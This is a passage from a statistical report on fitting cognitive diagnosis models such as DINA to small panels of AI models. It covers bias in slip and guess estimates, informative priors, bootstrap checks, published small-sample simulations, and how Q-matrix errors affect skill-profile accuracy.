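which exceeds the true rate by (1 − 2s) / (n + 2). The excess is positive whenever the true slip rate is below one half, and it is largest when slips are rare. With four masters and a true rate of 0.1, the average estimate is 0.23. If the true rate is 0.02, the average estimate is 0.18, nine times too high. Fifteen masters reduce the average for a true rate of 0.1 to 0.15, and 100 masters reduce it to 0.11. Oka and Okada found this upward bias in slip estimates under Beta(1, 1) priors. Guess rates on multi-skill items suffer less from it, because these items usually have many more non-masters than masters.

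An overestimated slip rate makes an item look less discriminating than it is. Failing the item then counts too little against mastery, so an AI model that fails it gets a higher probability of mastery than it should.

A flat prior on the profile shares has a similar effect. Chung and Johnson's version is equivalent to adding one imaginary AI model with each profile. With four skills, that adds 16 imaginary models to 30 real ones, and with eight skills it adds 256. If most real models have either all the skills or none, the imaginary ones shift the estimated shares towards mixed profiles that rarely occur.

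The Beta prior is popular mainly because it makes the arithmetic in step 4 easy. *Estimating CDMs Using the Slice-Within-Gibbs Sampler* (Xu, de la Torre and colleagues, 2020) describes a sampler that doesn't need a Beta prior. For each observed answer, the sampler draws a random threshold between 0 and the current probability of that answer. It then draws the item's parameters from the prior, restricted to values that keep every answer's probability above its threshold. This works with a prior of any shape, such as one in which items with high guess rates tend to have low slip rates. The smallest simulations used 500 respondents, so they don't show how the sampler behaves with 30.

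### Why logistic models can give several answers

The LCDM has no separate slip parameter, so the analyst calculates the slip rate from the terms that sum to a master's log-odds of success. Oka and Okada found that with small samples, the posterior for the slip rate could have several peaks in both the LCDM and the CRUM, a related logistic model.

One possible explanation is that priors that look vague on the log-odds scale can strongly favor extreme pass rates. For an item with two skills, a master's log-odds are the sum of four numbers: the intercept, one contribution for each skill and one for the combination. If each number has an independent normal prior with a standard deviation of 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 10. About 65% of the prior then lies where masters pass less than 1% or more than 99% of the time. Data from only four masters can't outweigh this prior, as data from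 hundreds would.

When a posterior has two peaks, its mean can fall between them, at a slip rate that both the prior and the data make unlikely. An evaluator who uses a logistic model should therefore plot the posterior for each slip rate before quoting its mean, and should also convert the prior to a probability of success before fitting the model.

### Informative priors and Bayes modal estimation

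An informative prior favours the values that the analyst expects. Sorrel and colleagues used Beta(5, 25), which has a mean of 0.167 and carries as much weight as 30 imaginary respondents, five of whom slip. One can use such a prior in a Gibbs sampler or in Bayes modal estimation, which adds it to EM. Step 4 of the EM algorithm then becomes

```
s_j = (expected slips + a − 1) / (expected masters + a + b − 2)
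```

and likewise for guess. This gives the posterior's highest point instead of its mean, and takes no longer than ordinary EM. With a flat prior, a and b are both 1 and the formula reduces to maximum likelihood, so Bayes modal estimation prevents boundary estimates only if the prior is informative.

The table gives the slip estimate under each method when we know which models are masters. It leaves out the constraint g < 1 − s.

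| Method | Four masters, no slips | Four masters, one slip | No masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0.25 | none |
| Gibbs, flat prior | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Bayes modal, Beta(5, 25) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Gibbs, Beta(5, 25) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The estimates in the last two rows are stable because they hardly depend on the data. Even if all four masters slipped, the Bayes modal estimate of slip would be only 0.25.

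Ma and Jiang (2021), in *Estimating Cognitive Diagnosis Models in Small Samples*, developed Bayes modal estimation for G-DINA together with monotonic constraints, which prevent an additional required skill from lowering the chance of success. Small samples are a bigger problem for G-DINA than for DINA because G-DINA splits respondents to a three-skill item into eight groups, so a panel of 30 AI models averages fewer than four per group. They found that their method was more likely to converge in small samples. It also gave more stable item parameters and more accurate classification if the prior was reasonable and the true success rates obeyed the constraints. In DINA, the constraint only requires that masters pass at least as often as non-masters. An evaluator should first fit DINA without it, because a wrong answer key can cause skilled AI models to fail an item more often than unskilled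 ones, and the constraint would hide that.

Sorrel and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 respondents, 30 items and five skills. Every true slip and guess rate was 0.2.

| Method | Average guess error | Average slip error | Overstatement of whole-profile accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.191 |
| Gibbs, flat prior | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.026 |
| Bayes modal, Beta(5, 25) | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
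| Gibbs, Beta(5, 25) | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.041 |

Gibbs sampling with a flat prior estimated slip hardly better than EM, but it removed most of the false confidence because it averages over uncertainty in the slip and guess rates. The informative prior cut the slip error by half or more.

That second result is weak evidence of accurate estimation because the prior's mean of 0.167 is only 0.033 away from the true value of 0.2, which all the items shared. Assigning 0.167 to every item without using the answers would have given an average slip error of 0.033, the same as the best method in the table and better than Bayes modal estimation. The simulation shows that a well-chosen prior keeps estimates away from the boundary, but not that the estimates can be used to distinguish good items from bad ones, because all the items were equally good.

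The prior has a drawback on real items, which do differ. Sorrel and colleagues also analysed 536 pupils' answers to the 20-item fraction test. EM estimated the guess rate of item 8 at 0.44, while the two methods with the informative prior estimated it at about 0.37. If the prior can move an estimate that far with 536 pupils, it will dominate the estimate with 30 AI models. The same data also produced a boundary estimate, a guess rate of 0.000 for item 3, so these can occur even with several hundred respondents.

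For item 12, EM gave a guess rate of 0.13 and Gibbs sampling with a flat prior gave 0.27. With so many pupils, a flat prior on the guess rate couldn't cause that large a difference by itself. The test's Q-matrix is incomplete and its eight skills allow 256 profiles, so the pupils' answers may not be enough to determine some of the guess rates, or the prior on the profile shares may have had a large effect.

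Sorrel and colleagues also refitted the fraction test to random samples of 100 pupils. EM's guess and slip estimates differed from those for all 536 pupils by 0.051 and 0.040 on average, which is about what sampling error would produce. For Gibbs sampling, they report a difference of only 0.001, even with the flat prior. This is implausibly small, because estimates under a flat prior have to follow the data. The running time was 28 minutes for both sample sizes, although simulated samples of 100 had taken about a minute, so they may have fitted the full data both times.

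An evaluator often has some basis for a prior, such as the item's format. It is sensible to expect a guess rate near 0.25 on a four-option multiple-choice item and close to 0 on a task that requires working code. It is safest to fit DINA under two different priors and report both sets of estimates. Where they disagree, the panel's data are not enough to determine the slip and guess rates.

### One error rate for the whole test

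Nájera and colleagues take a more drastic approach. Their restricted DINA model, R-DINA, replaces all the slip and guess rates with a single number φ (phi), the probability that any answer differs from the ideal response. If an AI model's answers to J items differ from a profile's ideal responses in d places, their probability under that profile is

```
φ^d × (1 − φ)^(J − d)
```

R-DINA uses a single error rate, φ, for both slips and guesses on every item, whereas the version that Lin and Xu analysed has one slip rate and one guess rate for the whole test. If we knew the profiles of 30 AI models that answered 20 items, and φ were 0.1, the standard error of its estimate would be 0.012. If all profiles are equally likely beforehand and φ is below one half, the most probable profile is the one with the fewest mismatches between predicted and actual responses, whatever the exact value of φ. R-DINA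 then assigns the same profiles as nonparametric classification, which only counts mismatches.

Nájera and colleagues tested R-DINA on data simulated from ordinary DINA, with 25 to 200 respondents and four or six skills. Average whole-profile accuracy was about the same for both models, at 0.56 for R-DINA and 0.55 for DINA. With 25 respondents, however, DINA's estimated accuracy was too high by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.02 for R-DINA. In the worst case, DINA's estimated accuracy was 0.999 when every respondent had been misclassified.

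R-DINA's drawback is that it provides no information about individual items. In the fraction data, EM gave item 13 a guess rate of 0.01 and a slip rate of 0.34, while R-DINA assigns 0.11 to both. R-DINA therefore can't help an evaluator find badly written tasks, but it is nearly as useful for skill profiles, at least when the items don't differ too much. Giving each family of similar tasks its own slip and guess rates would be a compromise.

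Fit statistics are a poor guide to choosing between the two models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, selected the model with the more accurate profile probabilities in only 17% of the simulated conditions. The CAIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, did so in 70%.

Newer methods for small samples are mostly designed for purposes other than estimating slip and guess. *DINA-BAG* (Arthur and Chang, 2024) estimates the share of the population that has each skill. It uses bagging, a machine learning technique, which here means fitting DINA to many resampled datasets and combining the results. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (2026) develops the nonparametric approach further.

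### A bootstrap for the evaluator's own suite

Published simulations rarely match an evaluator's panel and Q-matrix. A parametric bootstrap fills the gap by using the fitted model to generate artificial panels of the same size:

1. Fit DINA to the real answers and record the slip rates, guess rates and profile shares.
2. Draw a profile for each of N artificial AI models from the estimated shares.
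3. Generate their answers to the J items from the estimated slip and guess rates.
4. Refit the model to the artificial answers, with the same Q-matrix, estimator, priors and number of starting points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times.

For each item, the range containing the middle 95% of the refitted slip rates shows how unstable the estimate is, and the difference between their average and the rate that generated the data shows its bias. It also helps to record how often the estimate hits 0 or 1. For a three-skill item with a slip rate of 0.1 and a panel of 30, the refitted rates would form a spike at 0 and a scatter of much higher values, which a standard deviation would describe badly. Running 500 refits takes minutes with EM or Bayes modal estimation, but more than eight hours on a single processor with Gibbs sampling at a minute per refit.

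If the fitted slip rate is at its boundary of 0, the artificial masters never slip, so the estimate will look perfectly stable in the bootstrap. Resampling the real AI models has the same problem, because four masters that never slipped will show no slips however often we redraw them. To fix this, we can replace each 0 in step 3 with values that the data can't exclude, such as 0.1 and then 0.3, and run the bootstrap for each.

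The bootstrap also assumes that DINA and the Q-matrix are correct, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the spread it gives. The evaluator can still use it to detect a faulty suite by simulating 10,000 AI models and refitting from random starting values. The spread should then almost vanish. If a guess rate still varies widely between refits, a larger panel won't help, and the evaluator needs to change the items.

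## Simulations: how far slip and guess estimates miss

In a simulation, researchers choose the true slip and guess rates, generate answers from those rates and check how close the estimates come to them. They usually report bias and root mean square error (RMSE). Bias is the average signed error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so errors in both directions add to it and large errors count most. If a slip rate is 0.1 and the estimate is 0 half the time and 0.2 the other half, the bias is zero and the RMSE is 0.1.

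### Tests with 20, 40 and 160 respondents

Oka and Okada designed their simulation to resemble school classes, which makes it the closest match to a small panel of AI models. They varied five features of the data:

- **Respondents:** 20, 40 or 160.
- **Items:** 20 or 40.
- **Skills:** four or five.
- **Item quality:** good items had slip and guess rates between 0 and 0.15, and poor items had rates between 0.25 and 0.4.
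- **Q-matrix errors:** 0%, 10% or 20% of the entries were wrong.

For each combination, they generated 100 datasets and fitted DINA by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian sampling with flat priors. The skills were positively correlated, and some were rarer than others. In the four-skill tests, 80% of respondents had the most common skill and 20% had the rarest. A class of 20 therefore had about four students with the rarest skill, and fewer who had every skill needed for an item that combined it with another.

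The table gives the RMSE for tests with 20 items.

| Item quality | Respondents | Slip, maximum likelihood | Slip, Bayesian | Guess, maximum likelihood | Guess, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 0.193 | 0.277 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Good | 40 | 0.147 | 0.214 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Good | 160 | 0.102 | 0.127 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Poor | 20 | 0.350 | 0.135 | 0.179 | 0.106 |
| Poor | 40 | 0.292 | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
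| Poor | 160 | 0.175 | 0.109 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

These errors are very large for rates that differ so little between items. The good items' rates lie between 0 and 0.15, so assigning 0.075 to all of them would give an average error of about 0.04. Assigning 0.325 to all the poor items would work equally well. Every error in the table is larger than that, even with 160 respondents. For poor items and 20 respondents, maximum likelihood estimates of slip were slightly less accurate than a random number between 0 and 1 for each item, which would give an RMSE of about 0.34.

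Slip was harder to estimate than guess in every row. Oka and Okada's results for DINO suggest that the shortage of masters is the cause. DINO is the "or" counterpart of DINA, and its scarce group is non-masters. With 20 respondents and 20 good items, the maximum likelihood errors for DINO were 0.116 for slip and 0.179 for guess, almost the reverse of DINA's.

### Why each method looks good on some items

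In the table, maximum likelihood does better on good items and Bayesian estimation does better on poor ones. But each method does well mostly where its default answer happens to be near the truth, so this difference is a weak reason to choose a method by item quality.

With few masters, maximum likelihood defaults to a slip estimate of zero. Oka and Okada found slip estimates stuck at zero in the condition with 20 respondents and good items. An estimate of zero is off by only 0.075 on average when the items are good, but by 0.325 when they are poor. The low error on good items is therefore weak evidence that the method extracted any information about them from the responses.

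The flat prior pulls slip estimates towards 0.5, which is much closer to the poor items' true rates than to the good items'. With 20 respondents and 20 items, the Bayesian estimates of slip were too high by 0.244 on average for good items and by 0.063 for poor ones. Adding these biases to the true averages gives a typical estimate of 0.32 for a good item and 0.39 for a poor one. The true rates differed by 0.25, but the estimates differed by only 0.07. An evaluator looking for badly written tasks would lose most of the difference that identifies them, even though the RMSE for poor items looks acceptable. With 160 respondents, the typical estimates were 0.16 and 0.37, a large enough difference to be usable.

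Bayesian estimates from the LCDM, the more general logistic model, showed the opposite pattern. With 20 respondents and 20 items, their slip error was 0.143 for good items and 0.275 for poor ones. This fits the earlier explanation that vague priors on the log-odds scale favour extreme pass rates. A pass rate near 1 is about right for masters of a good item, so the priors distort the slip estimate less for good items than for poor ones.

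The averages also leave out some of the hardest cases. When maximum likelihood failed because everyone passed or everyone failed an item, Oka and Okada excluded the dataset from the results for all methods. An evaluator has only one dataset and can't discard it for this reason.

### Wrong Q-matrices inflate the error

The figures in the table are averages over both numbers of skills and all three levels of Q-matrix error, so two thirds of the conditions used a wrong Q-matrix. A test with 20 items and four skills has 80 entries in its Q-matrix, and at the 20% level 16 of them are wrong. Oka and Okada kept the single-skill items correct, so the other 16 items had an average of one mistake each.

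The wrong Q-matrix probably explains much of the error that remained with 160 respondents, because adding respondents reduces sampling error but not the error from a wrong Q-matrix. For good items on 40-item tests, the bias of the maximum likelihood slip estimates was 0.039 with 20 respondents, 0.042 with 40 and 0.045 with 160. For poor items, the bias stayed within 0.016 of zero.

Q-matrix errors distort the estimates for good items more because masters and non-masters differ more in how often they answer those items correctly. Suppose a missing Q-matrix entry causes 5% of an item's supposed masters to be non-masters. If the true slip and guess rates are both 0.075, the apparent slip rate rises by 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.043. If both are 0.325, it rises by only 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.018. Oka and Okada also found that Q-matrix errors affected the estimates for good items more.

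The averages are too pessimistic for an evaluator with a careful Q-matrix, but few evaluators can be sure they have one, as the annotators' rejections in Arda and colleagues' study showed. Mistakes in the Q-matrix would leave some error in the slip and guess estimates however many AI models were added.

### From 50 to 5,000 respondents

Sen and Cohen (2021), in *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Diagnostic Classification Models*, covered a much wider range of sample sizes and always fitted the correct Q-matrix. They simulated eight sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, tests of 12, 24 or 36 items, and three or five skills. Either a quarter or half of the respondents had each skill. They generated 100 datasets per condition and estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood.

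Their results are in log-odds, which convert to guess and slip rates as follows. In their version of DINA, an item's intercept is the log-odds that a non-master passes, and a second parameter, *e*, is the amount mastery adds. The true intercept was −1.1, which means a guess rate of 0.25. The true *e* was 3, so a master's log-odds of passing were 1.9 and the slip rate was 0.13. The table shows how far an error the size of the RMSE would move each rate.

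| Parameter | True value | With the smallest RMSE | With the largest RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (log-odds) | −1.1 | off by 0.037 | off by 0.628 |
| Resulting guess rate | 0.25 | 0.24 or 0.26 | 0.15 or 0.38 |
| *e* (log-odds) | 3 | off by 0.080 | off by 1.067 |
| Resulting slip rate, if the intercept is correct | 0.13 | 0.12 or 0.14 | 0.05 or 0.30 |

The slip figures are only a rough guide. Because *e* is the difference between the masters' and non-masters' log-odds, its error includes the errors in both estimates.

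The largest errors for *e* are also surprisingly small. They came from 12-item tests of three skills in which a quarter of the respondents had each skill. Given the correlation between skills, about seven or eight respondents out of 50 would have had both skills for a two-skill item. With a slip rate of 0.13, there is a one-in-three chance that none of them slips. The maximum likelihood estimate of *e* is then infinite, so a few such cases should push the RMSE far above 1. Either the software held these estimates at moderate values or the averages omitted them. Either way, the results for the smallest samples probably understate how often an estimate fails completely.

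With 24 or 36 items, the intercept's RMSE was above 0.20 for samples smaller than 200. An error of 0.20 would move the guess rate from 0.25 to about 0.21 or 0.29. With 12 items, the RMSE stayed above 0.10 even with 5,000 respondents. An error of 0.10 would move the same guess rate by about 0.02. If mastery were known and half of the 5,000 respondents were non-masters, the guess rate's standard error would be 0.009.

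The five-skill version of that 12-item test meets all of Gu and Xu's conditions, but only just, since three of its skills have exactly three items each. Estimates from such a test can therefore converge very slowly.

Sen and Cohen concluded that samples below 200 gave poor results and that precise estimates generally need at least 500 respondents. They recommended that test designers use 1,000 or more. Their standard was strict, as they noted that few errors for *e* were below 0.20 even with 1,000 respondents. An error of 0.20 would move the slip rate from 0.13 to about 0.11 or 0.15, which is accurate enough for most decisions about an evaluation suite.

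### Where the estimates settle

Xu and colleagues simulated at least 500 respondents, so their results show how DINA behaves when data are plentiful. They used 30 items, five skills, flat priors and a correct Q-matrix, and made all 32 skill profiles equally common. The table gives the RMSE for two levels of item quality.

| Respondents | Slip, true rates 0.1 | Guess, true rates 0.1 | Slip, true rates 0.2 | Guess, true rates 0.2 |
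|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.011 |

The errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents, as the theory predicts. Going from 500 to 3,000 respondents should divide the slip error by about 2.4, and it falls from 0.029 to 0.012. Bias is close to zero, at most 0.011 with 500 respondents and 0.003 with 3,000.

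With 500 respondents, the errors were about the same when slip and guess rates varied between items as when every rate was 0.1. In the varied condition, guess rates went up to 0.365 and slip rates up to 0.484, and the errors were 0.028 for slip and 0.014 for guess. The number of skills an item required mattered more. As it increased, slip estimates became much worse and guess estimates improved slightly.

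We can check these figures against Sorrel and colleagues, who also simulated 30 items and five skills with true rates of 0.2. With 2,000 respondents, all their methods had an average absolute error of about 0.01 for guess and 0.02 for slip, so the choice of estimator and prior made no practical difference. To compare their errors with Xu and colleagues' RMSE, we multiply them by about 1.25, which assumes the errors follow a bell curve. Their slip error of 0.018 under Gibbs sampling with a flat prior becomes an RMSE of 0.022. Applying the square-root rule to Xu and colleagues' figure for 500 respondents gives the same value. With 100 respondents, the rule gives 0.098 and Sorrel and colleagues' result converts to 0.105.

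The agreement at 100 respondents gives some reason to apply the rule to smaller samples. For 30 respondents, it predicts a slip RMSE of 0.12 when the true rates are 0.1, and 0.18 when they are 0.2. These figures are optimistic for a panel of 30 AI models because they assume a correct Q-matrix, evenly spread skills and 30 items, and ignore the extra bias from flat priors in very small samples.

The same rule gives an error of about 0.05 for 160 respondents and true rates of 0.1. Oka and Okada reported errors of 0.10 and 0.13 for good items, even though those items had slightly lower true rates. Differences in the test designs, such as the rarer skills, must explain part of the gap, but wrong Q-matrices are the most obvious cause.

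### More respondents or more items

Sen and Cohen used partial eta-squared to measure how much each factor in their simulations affected the RMSE. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains. The number of respondents had the largest effect, at 0.976 for the intercept and 0.985 for *e*, followed by test length, at 0.777 and 0.800. The number of skills (0.540 and 0.167) and the share of respondents who had each skill (0.420 and 0.339) had less effect.

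The ranking partly reflects the ranges they chose, because their largest sample was 100 times their smallest, while their longest test was only three times their shortest. A fair comparison of respondents with items requires looking at the effect of doubling each.

With a small panel, doubling the items reduces error very little. In Oka and Okada's simulations, the error in maximum likelihood slip estimates for poor items fell only from 0.350 to 0.337 when 20 respondents answered 40 items instead of 20. Doubling the respondents to 40 reduced it to 0.292. With 160 respondents, however, doubling the items cut the error by more than a quarter, from 0.175 to 0.127.

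With several hundred respondents, adding items can reduce error in slip estimates as much as adding respondents. *Deterministic Input, Noisy Mixed Modeling for Identifying Coexisting Condensation Rules* (2023) tested a related model in which different items may combine skills by different rules. In one set of conditions with high-quality items, 500 respondents and 15 items gave a slip RMSE of 0.054. Doubling the respondents reduced it to 0.038, and doubling the items instead reduced it to 0.035.

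Adding items only makes it clearer which respondents are masters. This hardly improves an item's slip estimate when the item has three or four masters, but it can help a great deal when there are a hundred. An evaluator with 30 AI models who wants better slip estimates should therefore look for more models before writing more tasks.

Adding items does not always help, even with larger samples. With good items and 160 respondents, the error in Oka and Okada's maximum likelihood slip estimates rose slightly, from 0.102 to 0.112, when the test grew from 20 items to 40. The likely reason is again the Q-matrix, because the added multi-skill items also added wrong entries to it.

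As the theory predicts, Sen and Cohen's guess estimates were worse when half of the respondents had each skill than when a quarter did, because there were fewer non-masters.

### How many AI models are enough

How much these errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the estimates. Evaluators often use them to find items that discriminate badly, which means estimating each item's discrimination, 1 − s − g. If the errors in slip and guess are independent, the error in discrimination is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table shows this error for the simulations above.

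| Simulation | Respondents | True discrimination | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oka and Okada, poor items, maximum likelihood | 20 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Oka and Okada, poor items, maximum likelihood | 40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Oka and Okada, poor items, maximum likelihood | 160 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Xu and colleagues, true rates 0.2 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Xu and colleagues, true rates 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

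With 20 respondents, the error is larger than the quantity being estimated, and with 40 it is nearly as large. Oka and Okada advise treating item estimates from samples of these sizes only as a reference, and even that seems to give too much weight to the estimated slip rate of a multi-skill item.

Between 100 and 200 respondents, the estimates can separate very good items from very bad ones but can't rank items of similar quality. At about 500, they are precise enough to compare individual items, provided the Q-matrix is right and the test isn't very short. Nájera and colleagues likewise report that, in earlier simulations, models of this kind generally needed more than 500 respondents and high-quality items for accurate parameters. Beyond 1,000, the slip error is about 0.03 or less in Xu and colleagues' simulations, and mistakes in the Q-matrix are likely to matter more than sampling error.

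Published applications in education mostly have enough respondents. Sorrel and colleagues cite a review in which the average sample was about 1,788. Most AI evaluations have too few respondents. Even OpenEval's largest panel has only about half of the 500 that Sen and Cohen recommend. Among the datasets described so far, only the one Arda and colleagues used, with 3,811 language models, would be large enough to estimate slip and guess separately for each item.

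## Simulations: when skill profiles survive poor slip and guess estimates

In Oka and Okada's simulations, the error in slip estimates from small samples was often larger than the true slip rate. DINA still gave most respondents the right skill profile when the items were good. This is possible because an AI model's profile depends mainly on its own answers, and slip and guess only determine how much each answer counts.

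### How an answer changes the odds of mastery

The odds of mastery are the probability that an AI model has a skill divided by the probability that it doesn't. On an item that requires only that skill, each answer multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

```
pass:      (1 − s) / g
failure:   s / (1 − g)
```

If slip and guess are both 0.1, passing an item multiplies the odds that the model has the required skills by 9, and failing it divides them by 9. If both are 0.3, the factor is only 2.3. The table applies these factors to three algebra items, starting from even odds.

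| Items passed | Probability of mastery, s = g = 0.1 | Probability of mastery, s = g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 7% |

In both columns, the best rule is to call an AI model a master if it passes at least two of the three items. The rule is right 97% of the time with the good items and 78% of the time with the poor ones. In a suite with three such items for each of four unrelated skills, the rule gets all four skills right for 89% of AI models if the items are good and 38% if they are poor. A larger panel can't improve these figures, because we calculated them as if slip and guess were known exactly.

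### Which estimation errors change a profile

A wrong slip or guess estimate changes a mastery decision only if it moves the probability of mastery across 50%, and many large errors don't. With 20 respondents and good items, Oka and Okada's Bayesian estimates were typically about 0.32 for slip and 0.16 for guess, while the true rates averaged 0.075. With those estimates, an AI model that passes two of three items has an 87% probability of mastery instead of the correct 92.5%. If it passes only one, the probability is 38% instead of 7.5%. Every decision stays the same even though the slip estimate is more than four times too high.

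Boundary estimates, such as the slip rates of 0.0001 in Oka and Okada's simulations, are more dangerous. With a guess rate of 0.1, a single failure on an item with this estimate divides the odds of mastery by 9,000, whereas a true slip rate of 0.1 would divide them by nine. Four passes on other items, each multiplying the odds by nine, would not offset that failure. If one of the three algebra items has this estimate and the other two have correct ones, the chance of misclassifying a true master rises from 3% to 11%.

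A slip estimate of zero does less harm when evaluators profile the panel that produced it. The estimate usually falls to zero because no master in the panel failed the item, so no master there loses credit for failing it. But evaluators may also hold the slip and guess estimates from one panel fixed when they profile a new AI model, a practice called calibration. A new model that has mastered algebra still has a 10% chance of failing the item, and would then lose nearly all its credit for algebra. Oka and Okada classified the same respondents whose answers had produced the estimates, so their accuracy figures don't include this risk.

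### Accuracy in class-sized samples

The next table gives the whole-profile accuracy Oka and Okada reported for DINA with a correct Q-matrix, averaged over their three sample sizes (20 to 160 respondents) and both numbers of skills. The nonparametric method uses no slip or guess estimates.

| Items | Method | Good items | Poor items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Maximum likelihood | 0.856 | 0.234 |
| 20 | Bayesian | 0.849 | 0.273 |
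| 20 | Nonparametric | 0.840 | 0.303 |
| 40 | Maximum likelihood | 0.950 | 0.325 |
| 40 | Bayesian | 0.950 | 0.387 |
| 40 | Nonparametric | 0.942 | 0.431 |

Item quality made a difference of more than 50 percentage points, and the choice of method at most 11. With good items, the three methods were within two points of each other, even though the Bayesian slip estimates were much less accurate than the maximum likelihood ones.

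Skill-wise accuracy, the share of correct decisions about whether a single skill is mastered, looks better but can mislead. For 20 poor items, it was 0.68 with maximum likelihood and 0.71 with the other two methods. Some skills were common and others rare in these simulations, so ignoring the answers and always choosing the more common status for each skill would have been right 70% of the time. Twenty poor items therefore added almost nothing to knowing how common each skill was. Twenty good items raised accuracy to about 0.96.

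Bad slip and guess estimates do less harm when the items are good, because masters and non-masters rarely give the same answers. With three items and slip and guess rates of 0.1, 24% of masters pass exactly two items, compared with 3% of non-masters, so almost any reasonable weights will lead to the right decision. With rates of 0.3, the shares are 44% and 19%. The evidence is then weak enough that a mistake about which item deserves more weight can easily reverse the decision.

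Kreitchmann and colleagues' simulations show how much accuracy is lost by having to estimate slip and guess. They point out that as the sample grows, accuracy rises towards the level it would reach if the true rates were known. For DINA with 30 items, five skills and true rates of 0.1, whole-profile accuracy was 0.90 with 100 respondents and 0.91 with 1,000, so better estimates improved accuracy by about one percentage point. With true rates of 0.3, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.35, but most profiles were still wrong.

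Adding items improved the accuracy of skill profiles much more than adding respondents did. With 100 respondents and slip and guess rates of 0.1, doubling the test from 15 items to 30 raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.90. Slip estimates in small panels, by contrast, improve more with added respondents than with added items.

Small samples reduce accuracy more with real items, at least under a more general model. Kreitchmann and colleagues fitted G-DINA to a 28-item English grammar test, using the item estimates from all 2,922 examinees in place of the unknown true values. On that basis, profiles from the full dataset had an accuracy of about 0.74, but profiles from samples of 100 had only about 0.55. DINA might lose less accuracy because it has fewer parameters to estimate, but the drop is a reason not to assume that small panels always give accurate profiles.

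### Classifying without slip and guess

Ma, de la Torre and Xu (2020), in *Bridging Parametric and Nonparametric Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis*, describe the nonparametric method that Chiu and Douglas published in 2013. For each profile, the Q-matrix implies a row of ideal answers, those that a respondent would give without any slips or guesses. The method counts how many observed answers differ from each ideal row and picks the profile with the fewest mismatches:

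```
mismatches = |x_1 − η_1| + |x_2 − η_2| + ... + |x_J − η_J|
```

Here x is the observed answer and η is the ideal answer, both 0 or 1. Suppose a suite has two algebra items, two geometry items and one item that needs both skills, in that order. An AI model passes both algebra items and the first geometry item but fails the other two items, so its row is 1 1 1 0 0.

| Profile | Ideal answers | Mismatches |
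|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 |
| Algebra only | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Geometry only | 0 0 1 1 0 | 3 |
| Both skills | 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 |

The method chooses "algebra only" and treats the pass on a geometry item as a guess.

Nonparametric classification has no slip or guess parameters to estimate, so it can profile a single AI model without a panel. Wang and Douglas proved in *Consistency of Nonparametric Classification in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2015) that under DINA and several similar models, its classifications become correct as the test grows, whatever the number of respondents. The items still have to be reasonable. If masters of a skill failed most of the items that require it, their answers would be closer to the ideal row of a non-master, and adding more such items would make the misclassification more likely.

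Ma and colleagues explain that the nonparametric method often agrees with DINA because both can be written as searches for the profile with the smallest total penalty. The nonparametric method gives every mismatch a penalty of 1, while DINA bases the penalty on the item's slip and guess rates, so an unexpected answer counts more on a good item than on a poor one. Equal weights are sensible when there is too little data to estimate better ones. This probably explains why simple counting beat maximum likelihood on Oka and Okada's poor items, where the slip estimates were close to random.

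Their simulations also favored equal weights, because all the items in a test were of similar quality. Suppose one algebra item has slip and guess rates of 0.05 and two others have rates of 0.35. Starting from even odds of mastery, an AI model that passes the first and fails the other two has an 85% probability of mastery, because the pass multiplies the odds by 19 and the two failures together divide them by only 3.4. Counting mismatches would classify it as a non-master. In a suite that mixes carefully written tasks with sloppy ones, even rough estimates of quality could be useful.

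Counting mismatches can also produce ties in a short suite. In the earlier three-item example, an AI model that fails only the combined item has one mismatch with each of three profiles. Counting can't separate them, though DINA gave "both skills" a lower probability than the other two. Counting also gives no probability for the selected profile. Nájera and colleagues' restricted DINA model provides one by adding a single error rate, while keeping the same classifications.

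*Cognitive diagnosis for small educational programs* (Chiu, Sun and Bian, 2018) extends the method to items where having some of the required skills helps. The ideal answer for a group with only some of those skills can then lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst estimates it from the average answers of the respondents currently assigned to the group. The procedure alternates between updating these averages and reassigning respondents. *Consistency Theory of General Nonparametric Classification Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Cui, Liu and Xu, 2023) proves that it converges on the correct results under weaker conditions than earlier proofs needed. But the extension again depends on a panel of respondents, and with four skills, 30 AI models spread over 16 profiles average fewer than two per group.

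### What a wrong Q-matrix does to profiles

Mistakes in the Q-matrix reduce accuracy far more than the choice of method does. The table shows whole-profile accuracy for good items in Oka and Okada's simulations as the share of wrong entries rises.

| Items | Method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Maximum likelihood | 0.856 | 0.768 | 0.581 |
| 20 | Bayesian | 0.849 | 0.743 | 0.507 |
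| 20 | Nonparametric | 0.840 | 0.744 | 0.557 |
| 40 | Maximum likelihood | 0.950 | 0.886 | 0.779 |
| 40 | Bayesian | 0.950 | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| 40 | Nonparametric | 0.942 | 0.842 | 0.629 |

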